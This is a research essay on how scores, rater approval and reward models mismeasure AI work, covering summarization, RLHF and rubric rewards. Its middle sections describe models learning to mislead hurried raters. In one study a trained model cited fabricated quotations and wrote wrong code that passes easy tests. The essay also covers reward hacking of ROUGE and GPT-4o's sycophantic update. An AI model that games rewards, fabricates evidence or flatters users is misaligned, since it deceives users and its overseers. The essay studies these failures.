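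Designers' verdicts on whole sets of work don't always match the qualities that a brief emphasizes either. Ren, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Design Anything, Design at Scale*, gave agents 228 briefs in 19 design fields, each asking for 6 to 24 related items. Designers chose which complete set they would hand to the client, without knowing which system had made each one. Two of the systems, OpenDesign and JarvisHub, ran on the same language model.

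| Measure, out of 100 | OpenDesign | JarvisHub |
|---|---|---|
| Requested files delivered | 95.2 | 87.6 |
| Factual requirements met | 69.6 | 68.0 |
| Consistent style across the set | 88.3 | 65.4 |
| Aesthetics, reduced for missing files | 82.3 | 80.2 |
| Designers' preference | 21.8 | 49.1 |

OpenDesign delivered more of the files and matched their style much better, yet the designers clearly preferred JarvisHub's sets. Without the reduction for missing files, the aesthetics scores are roughly 86 for OpenDesign and 92 for JarvisHub, which suggests that the designers may have cared more about attractive images than about complete and matching sets. This is only one pair of systems, and the designers' overall favorite in the same study also met the most requirements. But the result is a reason to be careful about treating a designer's preference as proof that a set of work meets its brief.

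### Screens that nobody used

The designers in the Figma study had the brief, the screenshots and the editable files, and they could consider usability when making their choices. But nobody used the interfaces to complete a task. The agents produced designs, not working applications. The model judges were instructed to mark behavior they couldn't see in a still image, such as what happens when a customer presses a button, as "not verified", and not to give a zero for that reason alone.

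Designers are trained to judge usability, so their estimates have some value. But unlike a customer, a designer who has read the brief already knows what the app is for and which screen comes next. A direct test of Foodgo would ask people who had never seen it to order two mild cheeseburgers, then record how many succeeded, how long they took and where they went wrong. The results might confirm the designers' ranking, or they might show that people admire the winning design most but order faster from a plainer one. Without such results, the 76.58 percent figure measures only agreement between two ways of inspecting a design.

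Designers who take over a file also use it by changing it. Two agents' designs for a travel app called Oloha Local received almost equal scores for appearance, 19.00 out of 26 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 19.44 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Both included a neat section listing the languages a guide speaks. In Claude's file, the section was one named group, which a designer can find by name and drag elsewhere. In DeepSeek's file, the heading, labels and bars were separate pieces, so moving the section meant selecting each one. The judges gave Claude's file 2.00 out of 2 for structure and DeepSeek's 0.11. The full rubric recorded this difference, but two points out of 53 have little effect on a total score.

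### Design intent in engineering models

DeepSeek's file lacked what engineers call "design intent." In computer-aided design (CAD), where engineers draw parts as adjustable digital models, the term refers to how a model should behave when someone edits it. *From XR Sketches to CAD* (2026) explains that two models can have the same shape and still respond differently to the same change. For example, two lines may both be 20 millimeters long, but lengthening one changes the other only if the engineer set them to be equal.

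In *HistCAD*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a model has the right shape but has lost these relationships. They took 500 models from academic collections and 500 from industry, and made a second version of each with the same shape. In the drawing to be edited, the second version kept only the rules that join the ends of lines. They then changed the same dimension in both versions.

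| Version | Academic: new size reached | Academic: relationships also kept | Industrial: new size reached | Industrial: relationships also kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 99.6% | 99.6% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Only joined ends | 100.0% | 53.0% | 82.4% | 36.6% |

A test that checked only whether the part reached its new size and rebuilt without errors would have rated the stripped models slightly higher, because they had fewer rules to satisfy. The drop is large partly because Dong and colleagues used only edits that kept every relationship in the edited drawing when all the rules were present. The drop doesn't show how often engineers run into this problem in practice.

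The researchers also trained a language model to supply the missing rules. In one case its rules matched the originals almost perfectly, and 21 of the 22 required relationships and dimensions still held after an edit to a diameter. The exception was a circle and an arc whose centers should have coincided but were 0.289 millimeters apart. Nobody would notice that error on a nameplate, but it could ruin a part that has to turn.

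## A summarizer trained one passage at a time

A misleading score does more damage when developers train on it, because the model learns to produce more of whatever scores well. OpenAI's 2021 book summarizer is a useful case because people mostly judged its work in pieces, and its finished summaries often failed to tell a story. It is less clear whether judging the pieces separately caused that failure.

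### How a reward changes a model

In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several outputs for the same request, and each output gets a score. Training then makes the outputs with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. If output i scores r_i and the group's average is μ, its advantage is

A_i = r_i − μ

A positive advantage raises the output's probability and a negative one lowers it. Many methods also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which changes the size of the adjustment but not its direction. Others replace the group's average with a predicted score.

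Suppose a model writes four summaries of the same novel. One scorer rates each sentence on its own, out of 10, and averages the ratings, so the order of the sentences doesn't affect the result. Another reads the whole summary and rates how well it tells the story.

| Summary | Sentence score | Advantage | Whole-summary score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good sentences in a sensible order | 7 | 0 | 9 | +3 |
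| B: the sentences of A, shuffled | 7 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| C: polished sentences about unconnected events | 9 | +2 | 4 | −2 |
| D: plainer sentences that connect the events | 5 | −2 | 8 | +2 |
| Average | 7 | | 6 | |

A and B get the same sentence score, so training on that score doesn't teach the model to write A instead of B. Sentence scores do more harm with C and D, because D loses marks for its many sentences like "This was the brother Anna had thought dead", each of which connects two events but looks ordinary alone. Training on sentence scores therefore makes summaries like C more common and summaries like D rarer, while training on whole-summary scores does the opposite.

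Good sentences and a clear story often go together. If C had also been the most coherent of the four, training on sentence scores would have improved coherence by accident. So the effect of leaving coherence out of a reward depends partly on which outputs the model produces.

### A novel in 200 passages

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, wanted to train a model on human judgments of book summaries, but reading a book took a rater more than 12 hours. In the time that 100,000 judgments of short pieces required, raters could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books. The model, a version of GPT-3, could also read only 2,048 tokens at a time. The researchers therefore split the job:

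1. A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, on average about 200 per book.
2. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens.
3. The program joined 10 to 13 neighboring summaries, and the model summarized the result in at most 192 tokens.
4. The process continued with up to eight summaries at a time until one was left, usually after two more rounds. The final summary had at most 384 tokens.

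At each step, the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, so that each new summary could follow on from the last.

Raters first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then chose the better summary in each pair the model wrote for the same input. They were told to look for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and at higher levels for larger themes instead of a series of events. A reward model trained on these choices supplied the reward.

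Training rewarded each summary only for itself, and "no rewards propagate to other nodes of the tree." If the summary of an early passage leaves out a clue that explains the ending, its reward stays the same even if the final summary makes no sense as a result.

Raters also compared each summary only with its direct input, and above the lowest level that input was also machine-written. A summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake therefore counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let raters consult the book, but this would have made the raters' task harder and the software more complicated.

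Wu and colleagues evaluated the finished summaries on 40 popular books from 2020. Two raters read each book, wrote their own summaries, and scored the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best large model got a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15 percent, but its average score was well below that of the human summaries. Scores for whole books were also significantly lower than those for any of the separate summarizing tasks. The researchers attribute this to errors that build up from level to level. The raters of whole books had also read the books, so they could notice faults that someone comparing a summary only with its direct input would miss.

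Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries "often read more as a list of events from the book" than as a coherent summary, and Goyal and colleagues later marked many coherence errors in them. The raters reported that the model confused characters and often missed the essence of a book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president.

In Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost, while her friend Mo survives. In one of the model's summaries, Mo dies in the crash but later appears at a wedding, where she sends someone to dance with her mother. Each sentence is clear enough on its own, but the summary got an overall score of 2.

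### Narrow rewards or missing context

The rewards could explain these faults, but so could the model's limited view of the book. A person who had to summarize a novel from 200 separate passages might also produce a list of events, even if their pay depended only on the finished summary.

Wu and colleagues blame missing context for some of the errors. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance. Wu and colleagues also describe themes that develop through small details, such as slowly building resentment, where no single detail seems important enough for a chapter summary. Rewarding the final summary might teach a model to keep such details, but only if it could tell from the passage which ones would matter later.

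Some of the study's results suggest that the rewards were not the main cause. In the last phase of training, raters compared summaries at every level, including the final one, so part of the reward depended on how well the final summary read. Yet models trained this way did no better than one trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary that combined them. The last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than its predecessor.

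However, this wasn't a good test of whole-summary rewards. Raters agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so comparisons at higher levels were noisy. The researchers had also done little tuning of the large models and couldn't rule out a bug.

Another model learned only to imitate the human-written summaries, without reward training. It worked through books in the same pieces, but at the larger model size its whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than those of the reward-trained model. One of them, for Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom*, described the same quarrel about a funeral twice in the same words. The reward-trained model had learned from more data, and the scores measured overall quality, so coherence could still have suffered. But the overall improvement makes it less likely that the rewards did serious harm.

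Coherence errors also appear without this kind of training. Chang and colleagues used the same split-and-merge method with GPT-4 through prompting alone, and their proofreaders still found hundreds of errors. The researchers also varied how much of a book Claude 2 could read at once.

| Method | Coherence score, pieces of 2,048 tokens | Coherence score, pieces of 88,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Merging separate summaries | 91.1 | 90.3 |
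| Updating one running summary | 78.6 | 90.9 |

More context made no real difference to merging, the method closest to Wu and colleagues'. It helped updating a great deal, but Chang and colleagues think this is because larger pieces require fewer rounds of revision and compression. The score also doesn't account for what a summary leaves out, so these results don't establish missing context as the cause either.

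A better experiment would train four versions of one model on the same books. Two would read a passage at a time and two the whole book. In each pair, one version would earn a reward for each part of its work and the other only for the finished summary. People who had read the books would then judge the summaries from all four. If narrow rewards were the problem, rewarding the finished summary would improve the summaries whichever way the model read. If missing context were the problem, reading the whole book would improve them under either reward.

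No published study appears to have done this for book summaries. Wu and colleagues couldn't have, because a whole book didn't fit in GPT-3's input. Newer models can take in a full book at once. *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (2024) included a method that did this in one step, alongside methods based on merging and updating. Collecting the human judgments would still be expensive.

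### Earlier evidence from short texts

Two earlier studies give clearer evidence that a reward can do harm. Both changed how the model was trained but not the short texts it read, so missing context can't explain the results.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE-L, the word-order version of the overlap metric, as a reward for summarizing news articles. For each article, the model wrote one summary by sampling words according to their probabilities and another by always taking the most probable word. If the sampled summary scored higher, training made it more likely. Other versions of the model learned to predict the next word of human-written summaries, or were trained both ways. For 100 articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10.

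| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human summaries | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training with the reward produced the highest ROUGE score and by far the least readable summaries. A summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button starts well but soon breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the imitation model's summary of the same article. The fragments share words with the human summary, and ROUGE does not penalize unfinished sentences.

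These faults appear within single sentences, so the result concerns fluency more than global coherence. Still, it shows that training can destroy a quality the model already had if the reward leaves it out. Adding imitation back to the training restored fluency because it kept the model close to ordinary prose. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) kept this combination of imitation and reward for the same reason, and added rewards for important content and logical consistency.

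*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) replaced ROUGE with a reward model. Raters compared complete summaries, each at most 48 tokens long, of Reddit posts. They preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the reward model to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation.

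The researchers then trained a series of models to optimize the reward more and more strongly. At first, raters liked the summaries better. With stronger training, raters liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more.

This is over-optimization. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so its predictions are less reliable for unusual summaries. If it wrongly gives one a high score, training makes similar summaries more common, and the error has more and more influence on what the model writes. (People can also approve of wrong answers themselves, which is a separate problem.)

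To limit the effect, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R = r(x, y) − β log[π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, and the two π terms are the probabilities of that summary under the model in training and under the original imitation model. If training has made a summary 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, so with β at 0.05 the summary loses about 0.15 points. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

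Wu and colleagues used the same penalty. They also started each new round of reinforcement learning from the imitation model, because continuing from an already rewarded model narrowed its writing. At one point, the model strongly favored summaries that began by saying that someone "reflects".

Summaries optimized for ROUGE started getting worse sooner than those optimized for the reward model, and the best of them were not as good. The learned reward was also more sensitive to order. When Stiennon and colleagues shuffled a text's first three sentences, the larger reward model scored the original order higher 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Wu and colleagues trained their reward model in much the same way, so it was probably also sensitive to order within a short summary. But it could not detect whether that summary would fit into a good account of the book.

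### Rewards for longer documents

Developers have since changed how they collect and use preferences. *OUTLINEFORGE* (2026) lists two important extensions. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human raters. Direct preference optimization trains on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. Neither method determines how much of a document the judge compares at once.

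*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) still summarizes long texts in pieces but brings source text back in when it merges the summaries. This gives the model a chance to correct an early misreading, which Wu and colleagues' system had no way to correct.

Some newer methods reward the complete output, as *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) does with a combined score for length, writing quality and format. But the closest recent comparison favors rewarding each paragraph over rewarding the whole report. In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write research reports from a question and an outline. In one version, a model judge scored the finished report. In the other, the model wrote one paragraph at a time, and the judge scored eight candidates for each.

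| Training of Qwen3-32B | Report quality, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No reward training | 35.85 |
| One score per report | 36.03 |
| One score per paragraph | 38.84 |

Human raters also ranked the reports with paragraph rewards best on average. But the average ranks of the three versions add up to 6.97 instead of the 6 expected from ranks of 1, 2 and 3, so the size of that advantage is hard to interpret.

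Xu and colleagues explain the result by credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of an output led to its score. Suppose a report has five good paragraphs and one terrible one, and its overall score is below the group's average. Training on that score makes all six paragraphs less likely. If each paragraph has its own score, training can discourage only the bad one.

A control experiment on a smaller model supports this explanation. The model wrote paragraph by paragraph, but every paragraph was given the whole report's score. It scored 34.16, compared with 33.42 for one score per report and 35.61 for separate paragraph scores. About two-thirds of the improvement came from giving each paragraph its own credit.

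The judge scored each paragraph on its relevance to the question, its fit with the outline and its coherence with everything before it, so this result doesn't favor judging paragraphs in isolation. Removing the coherence score lowered the larger model's result from 38.84 to 36.04, almost exactly what one score per report had achieved. Removing either of the other scores had a similar effect. Reports divided into six segments did better than those with two, four, eight or ten, so smaller segments weren't always better.

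The outline had also settled much of the overall structure, so the model didn't have to learn to plan a report. A judge who has read only the earlier paragraphs can't know what comes later, so a report could raise a question in its second paragraph and never return to it without any paragraph losing marks.

The whole-report version may also have been a weak baseline. Its training collapsed without a penalty like the one Stiennon and colleagues used, and soon stopped improving with one. The same model judge supplied both the rewards and the main test scores, although a different judge ranked the methods in the same order.

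*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested more than 20 reward models on long outputs and found that the models still judge these poorly. How well they spotted an error varied with its position and the length of the text. A developer may therefore have to choose between a reliable score for a paragraph and an unreliable one for the whole report.

Another option is to reward a part for fitting its surroundings, but only if it is sound on its own. *READ More than What You See* (2026) trains a model to describe film clips aloud for people who can't see them. A description earns extra reward for fitting the surrounding story only if it is accurate enough about its own clip. Otherwise, the model could earn the extra reward by inventing details that suit the plot.

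*RLDE* (2026), a system for editing student essays, leaves its measures of coherence out of the reward and uses them only for testing, so training doesn't directly reward the model for inflating them. One of them, the average similarity of neighboring sentences, is the kind of measure that ranked GPT-3.5's stories above *The New Yorker*'s, but the researchers also had people rate the flow of whole essays.

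## Models trained on the approval of hurried raters

The Reddit summarizer that Stiennon and colleagues over-trained got worse because its reward model mispredicted what people would like. A more accurate reward model would have helped there, but it would not help when people approve of wrong answers, because a reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would still reward those answers. People are most likely to approve of wrong answers when they have a lot to check and only a few minutes to do it.

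In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models with a reward based on human approval, makes such mistakes more common. They used tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

### Two tasks with known answers

In the first task, a model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers, and wrote an argument for its choice. Several people with no time limit had already settled the right answer. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

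Both models had about 7 billion parameters and had first learned to imitate existing arguments or programs. Wen and colleagues then trained them further with one of three rewards:

- A task-specific reward model for the questions learned from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments.
- A general reward model, also for the questions, learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots.
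- The reward for a program was 1 if it passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

The third reward uses two tests and is designed to imitate how people check code. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63) and higher than the full set of tests (0.49).

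The hurried raters judged outputs from the models before and after training, without knowing which model had produced each one. They didn't supply the rewards used in training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the passage available, though reading it in full would take about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

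### More approval without more correct answers

Training raised approval in all three experiments but barely changed how often the models were correct.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
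| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column includes only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, more than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

Error rates rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones. They rose for 71 and 76 percent of the readers in the two question experiments and for 90 percent of the programmers, though with only ten programmers, that increase was barely significant (p = 0.049). The raters didn't try less hard, either. The readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

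Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge 160 of the problems. Correctness improved, and raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than with the other rewards. This suggests that the choice of reward caused the problem, and that reinforcement learning doesn't always make wrong answers more persuasive.

### How the wrong outputs changed

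Before training, the question-answering model's arguments often showed when it was wrong. It might start by defending one answer and end up supporting the other, or cite evidence unrelated to its choice. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it cited looked better.

One question concerned the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. It supported this with apparent quotations from the passage that gave figures for how much open access would add to the British and American economies. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. Even if the figures were real, they would concern national economies, not publishers' income. The rater agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

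The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all three to five tests a rater tried, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one case the trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent of the full tests and the original model's passed 58.3 percent, but the rater caught only the original model's mistake. The researchers suggest that the trained model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that a model rewarded for programs that pass two easy tests will often write programs that pass other easy tests too.

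The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more branches, so raters had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. They also had fewer of the common errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Avoiding those errors is an improvement, but it also removed a clue that the rest of the program might be wrong.

### A reward model that never had the passage

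The most serious challenge to the study is that its reward models for the questions didn't receive the passage during training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the original code and found that these models received the question, the two answers and the argument. They could score how convincing an argument sounded but couldn't check it against the passage.

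The model in training was not much better off, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the questions had become impossible to answer with confidence. When they ran the original code themselves, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the other changes but removed the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the text.

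According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information on purpose, because real raters can't check everything either. That is a fair defense of the reward model, which stands in for a person who hasn't read the passage, but a weaker defense of cutting the passage for the model in training, since a developer who wanted correct answers would normally supply the text. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the model has little chance of finding the right ones, but not that ordinary preference training makes models misleading.

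Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human raters, so they know their model gave more correct answers but not whether its remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. They also didn't rerun the other question experiment or the programming one. They found that the programming experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, although they would be surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

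Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only two tasks, one level of rater skill and yes-or-no verdicts on correctness. They didn't vary the time limits, so the study can't show how much better the raters would have done with an hour. The models are small and old by current standards, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages from a 2026 model.

### Length and a confident tone

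Some features that win approval are much simpler than a fabricated quotation. In Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, the feature was length. The researchers trained Llama-7B models on three sets of preferences, then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except the number of tokens:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length in tokens. For general questions L is 156, so an answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5, whatever they contain.

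Model judges preferred the length-trained model's answers to the starting model's 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a model trained with the ordinary reward model. The figures were 64 and 63 percent on conversations, and 59 and 58 percent on technical questions.

The judges were responding to more than length. On the general questions, the length-trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens. When the researchers instead kept the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the average was 141 tokens, but the judges preferred those answers only 48 percent of the time. Training for length must have changed the content as well, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive.

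Singhal and colleagues also found that, among answers of similar length, only 2 percent of the improvement in reward remained on general questions, 27 percent on conversations and 53 percent on technical questions. The technical answers had started near the maximum length, so they could gain less reward by getting longer. Technical quality may also depend more on content.

A confident tone can affect how raters judge facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and hid these instructions from the raters. Crowd workers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The crowd workers missed some errors, and they missed more in the assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowd workers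 thought the cautious answers had more.

Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. That figure alone doesn't show that tone raises ratings, because better answers may deserve more confidence. The comparison of error counts is stronger evidence, although the researchers who made the expert judgments were also testing a hypothesis.

### What reward models and model judges prefer now

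Later studies changed one feature of an answer at a time to separate its effect from that of quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they were longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. A vague answer about the benefits of exercise, for example, says that it "supports health, and enhances well-being" without explaining how. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three model judges.

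The reward models preferred the list version 89.5 percent of the time and the longer version 60.1 percent. Across all five features, their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. The conflict rate was above 50 percent for jargon and vagueness, and lowest for lists, which people also tended to like.

On average, people in the study were slightly less likely to choose an answer if it had one of these features (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to choose it (0.36). So the models' preferences don't simply copy those people's tastes. The training data may partly explain them. When only one of two answers used technical jargon, the people who labeled that data chose it 54.4 percent of the time, and when only one used a list, they chose it 65.5 percent of the time. A reward model can turn a slight tendency like the one for jargon into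 a strong preference, especially if jargon often appears in answers that are good for other reasons.

Developers have tried to remove these biases, with mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. An older one favored long answers, but several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. All five preferred unhedged wrong answers to the same answers with a hedge. When the researchers added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

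Correcting one bias during training can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, subtracted a penalty for length from the reward:

R' = R − λ · (tokens / 100)

With λ at 4, for instance, an answer of 300 tokens loses 12 points. The trained model wrote shorter answers, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its score on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. A developer who checked only answer length would have called the correction a success. The experiment used one small model, but this lesson for evaluation applies more generally.

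Researchers now test for a wider range of such biases. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark with separate tests for length, appeals to authority, attractive presentation, assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone and concreteness. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of an honest answer. Written guidance against sycophancy doesn't necessarily keep a reward model from favoring it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a model judge chose between answers guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to those choices still rewarded it.

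### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new reward signal in the update, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

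OpenAI still considers these clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it found that they can favor agreeable replies. The new signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

In an earlier statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said its GPT-4o update focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who asks whether to quit a job and start a business may give an enthusiastic reply a thumbs-up, but that rating can't reflect how the business is doing a year later.

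The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before release, even though its own guidelines discouraged the behavior and its staff had discussed the risk. The company trusted the users' approval over the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

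The trial measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal a problem that users liked. But OpenAI has published no figures and no comparison with a version that lacked the thumbs signal. It calls its account an early assessment, and the other changes may have mattered more than that signal.

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people chose the flattering version only about half the time, while model judges chose it roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time. The people in the study were reading praise addressed to someone else, whereas ChatGPT users were receiving it themselves, which may explain why the result seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of its users. Outside raters might therefore miss a problem that appears when people rate their own conversations.

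### When approval tracks purpose

Preference training has plainly made models more useful, and any account of its faults has to explain why. People preferred the Reddit summarizer's reward-trained summaries to human-written ones. That preference is itself a measure of approval, but a person can read a short post and its summary in a minute or two and see whether the summary leaves out the point. Chandna and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on approval. Their reward model, trained on ordinary human preferences, raised accuracy by 23 points once it had the passage.

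A little arithmetic shows when approval is a good guide. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, a the probability that a rater approves a right answer, and b the probability that the rater approves a wrong one. Then

Approval = p · a + (1 − p) · b

If raters approve a fraction a of right answers and a fraction b of wrong ones, each additional percentage point of right answers raises approval by a − b percentage points. The reward for being right therefore depends on how well raters can tell right answers from wrong ones.

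Suppose 50 of a model's 100 answers are right. A rater who can check them approves 95 percent of the right answers and 5 percent of the wrong ones, so ten more right answers bring nine more approvals. A hurried rater approves 60 percent of the right answers and 50 percent of the wrong ones, so the same improvement brings only one more approval. If the model instead makes its 50 wrong answers more persuasive, and the hurried rater now approves 70 percent of them, it gains ten approvals. Training on this rater's approval favors persuasion unless correctness is much easier to improve.

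The gap between a and b is widest when the work is short, the rater has everything needed to check it, and any fault would be obvious immediately. It narrows as the work gets longer, because a rater who can't finish the source has to trust the argument about it. More time helps only if the rater can use it. Wen and colleagues based their task-specific reward on judgments from people who had no time limit but didn't have the full passage. That reward increased approved wrong answers about as much as the general one did.

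Expertise matters for the same reason. The programmers in the study knew Python and could run the code, yet they approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Someone who couldn't read code would have even less basis for judging it, although Wen and colleagues didn't test such raters. Some faults appear too late for any rater to catch, such as a program design that causes trouble only when the requirements change.

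Raters' approval can measure one quality of an answer well and another poorly. Hosking and colleagues compared overall ratings with specific errors and found that refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors had much less weight. Raters also agreed more closely on whether an answer was a refusal (0.94) than on whether it was factually correct (0.64). Training on such ratings should make a model more willing to help, and so more useful, but it rewards factual accuracy much less. A patient who asks about a new medicine can tell whether the reply answers the question and is easy to follow, but probably can't tell whether the dose is correct, so a thumbs-up is weak evidence that it is.

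## Training against rubrics that describe the whole work

A patient can't tell whether the dose in a chatbot's reply is correct, but someone who knows the correct dose can write it into a rubric before training begins, along with whatever else a good reply needs. A model judge can then check each reply against the rubric. Training this way may help correct rewards that favor plausible parts, because the judge reads the complete reply and the rubric states what the reply has to do. How well it works in practice depends heavily on how developers combine the criteria into one number.

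### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, developed the method for questions in medicine and science:

1. A strong language model receives a question and a reference answer, and writes a rubric for that question alone. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
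3. A model judge, GPT-4o-mini, checks each answer against the rubric, which yields one reward per answer.
4. Training favors the answers with above-average rewards.

In one version, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the results:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weight w_j is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for those about avoiding pitfalls. In another version, the judge reads the answer and the rubric together and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

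One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units, but correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending about 150), three important ones, an optional one and a pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer could include the calculation, the reason doctors start with a partial dose and a warning about the risks, but no recommended dose. It would miss one essential criterion and earn 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, without answering the question.

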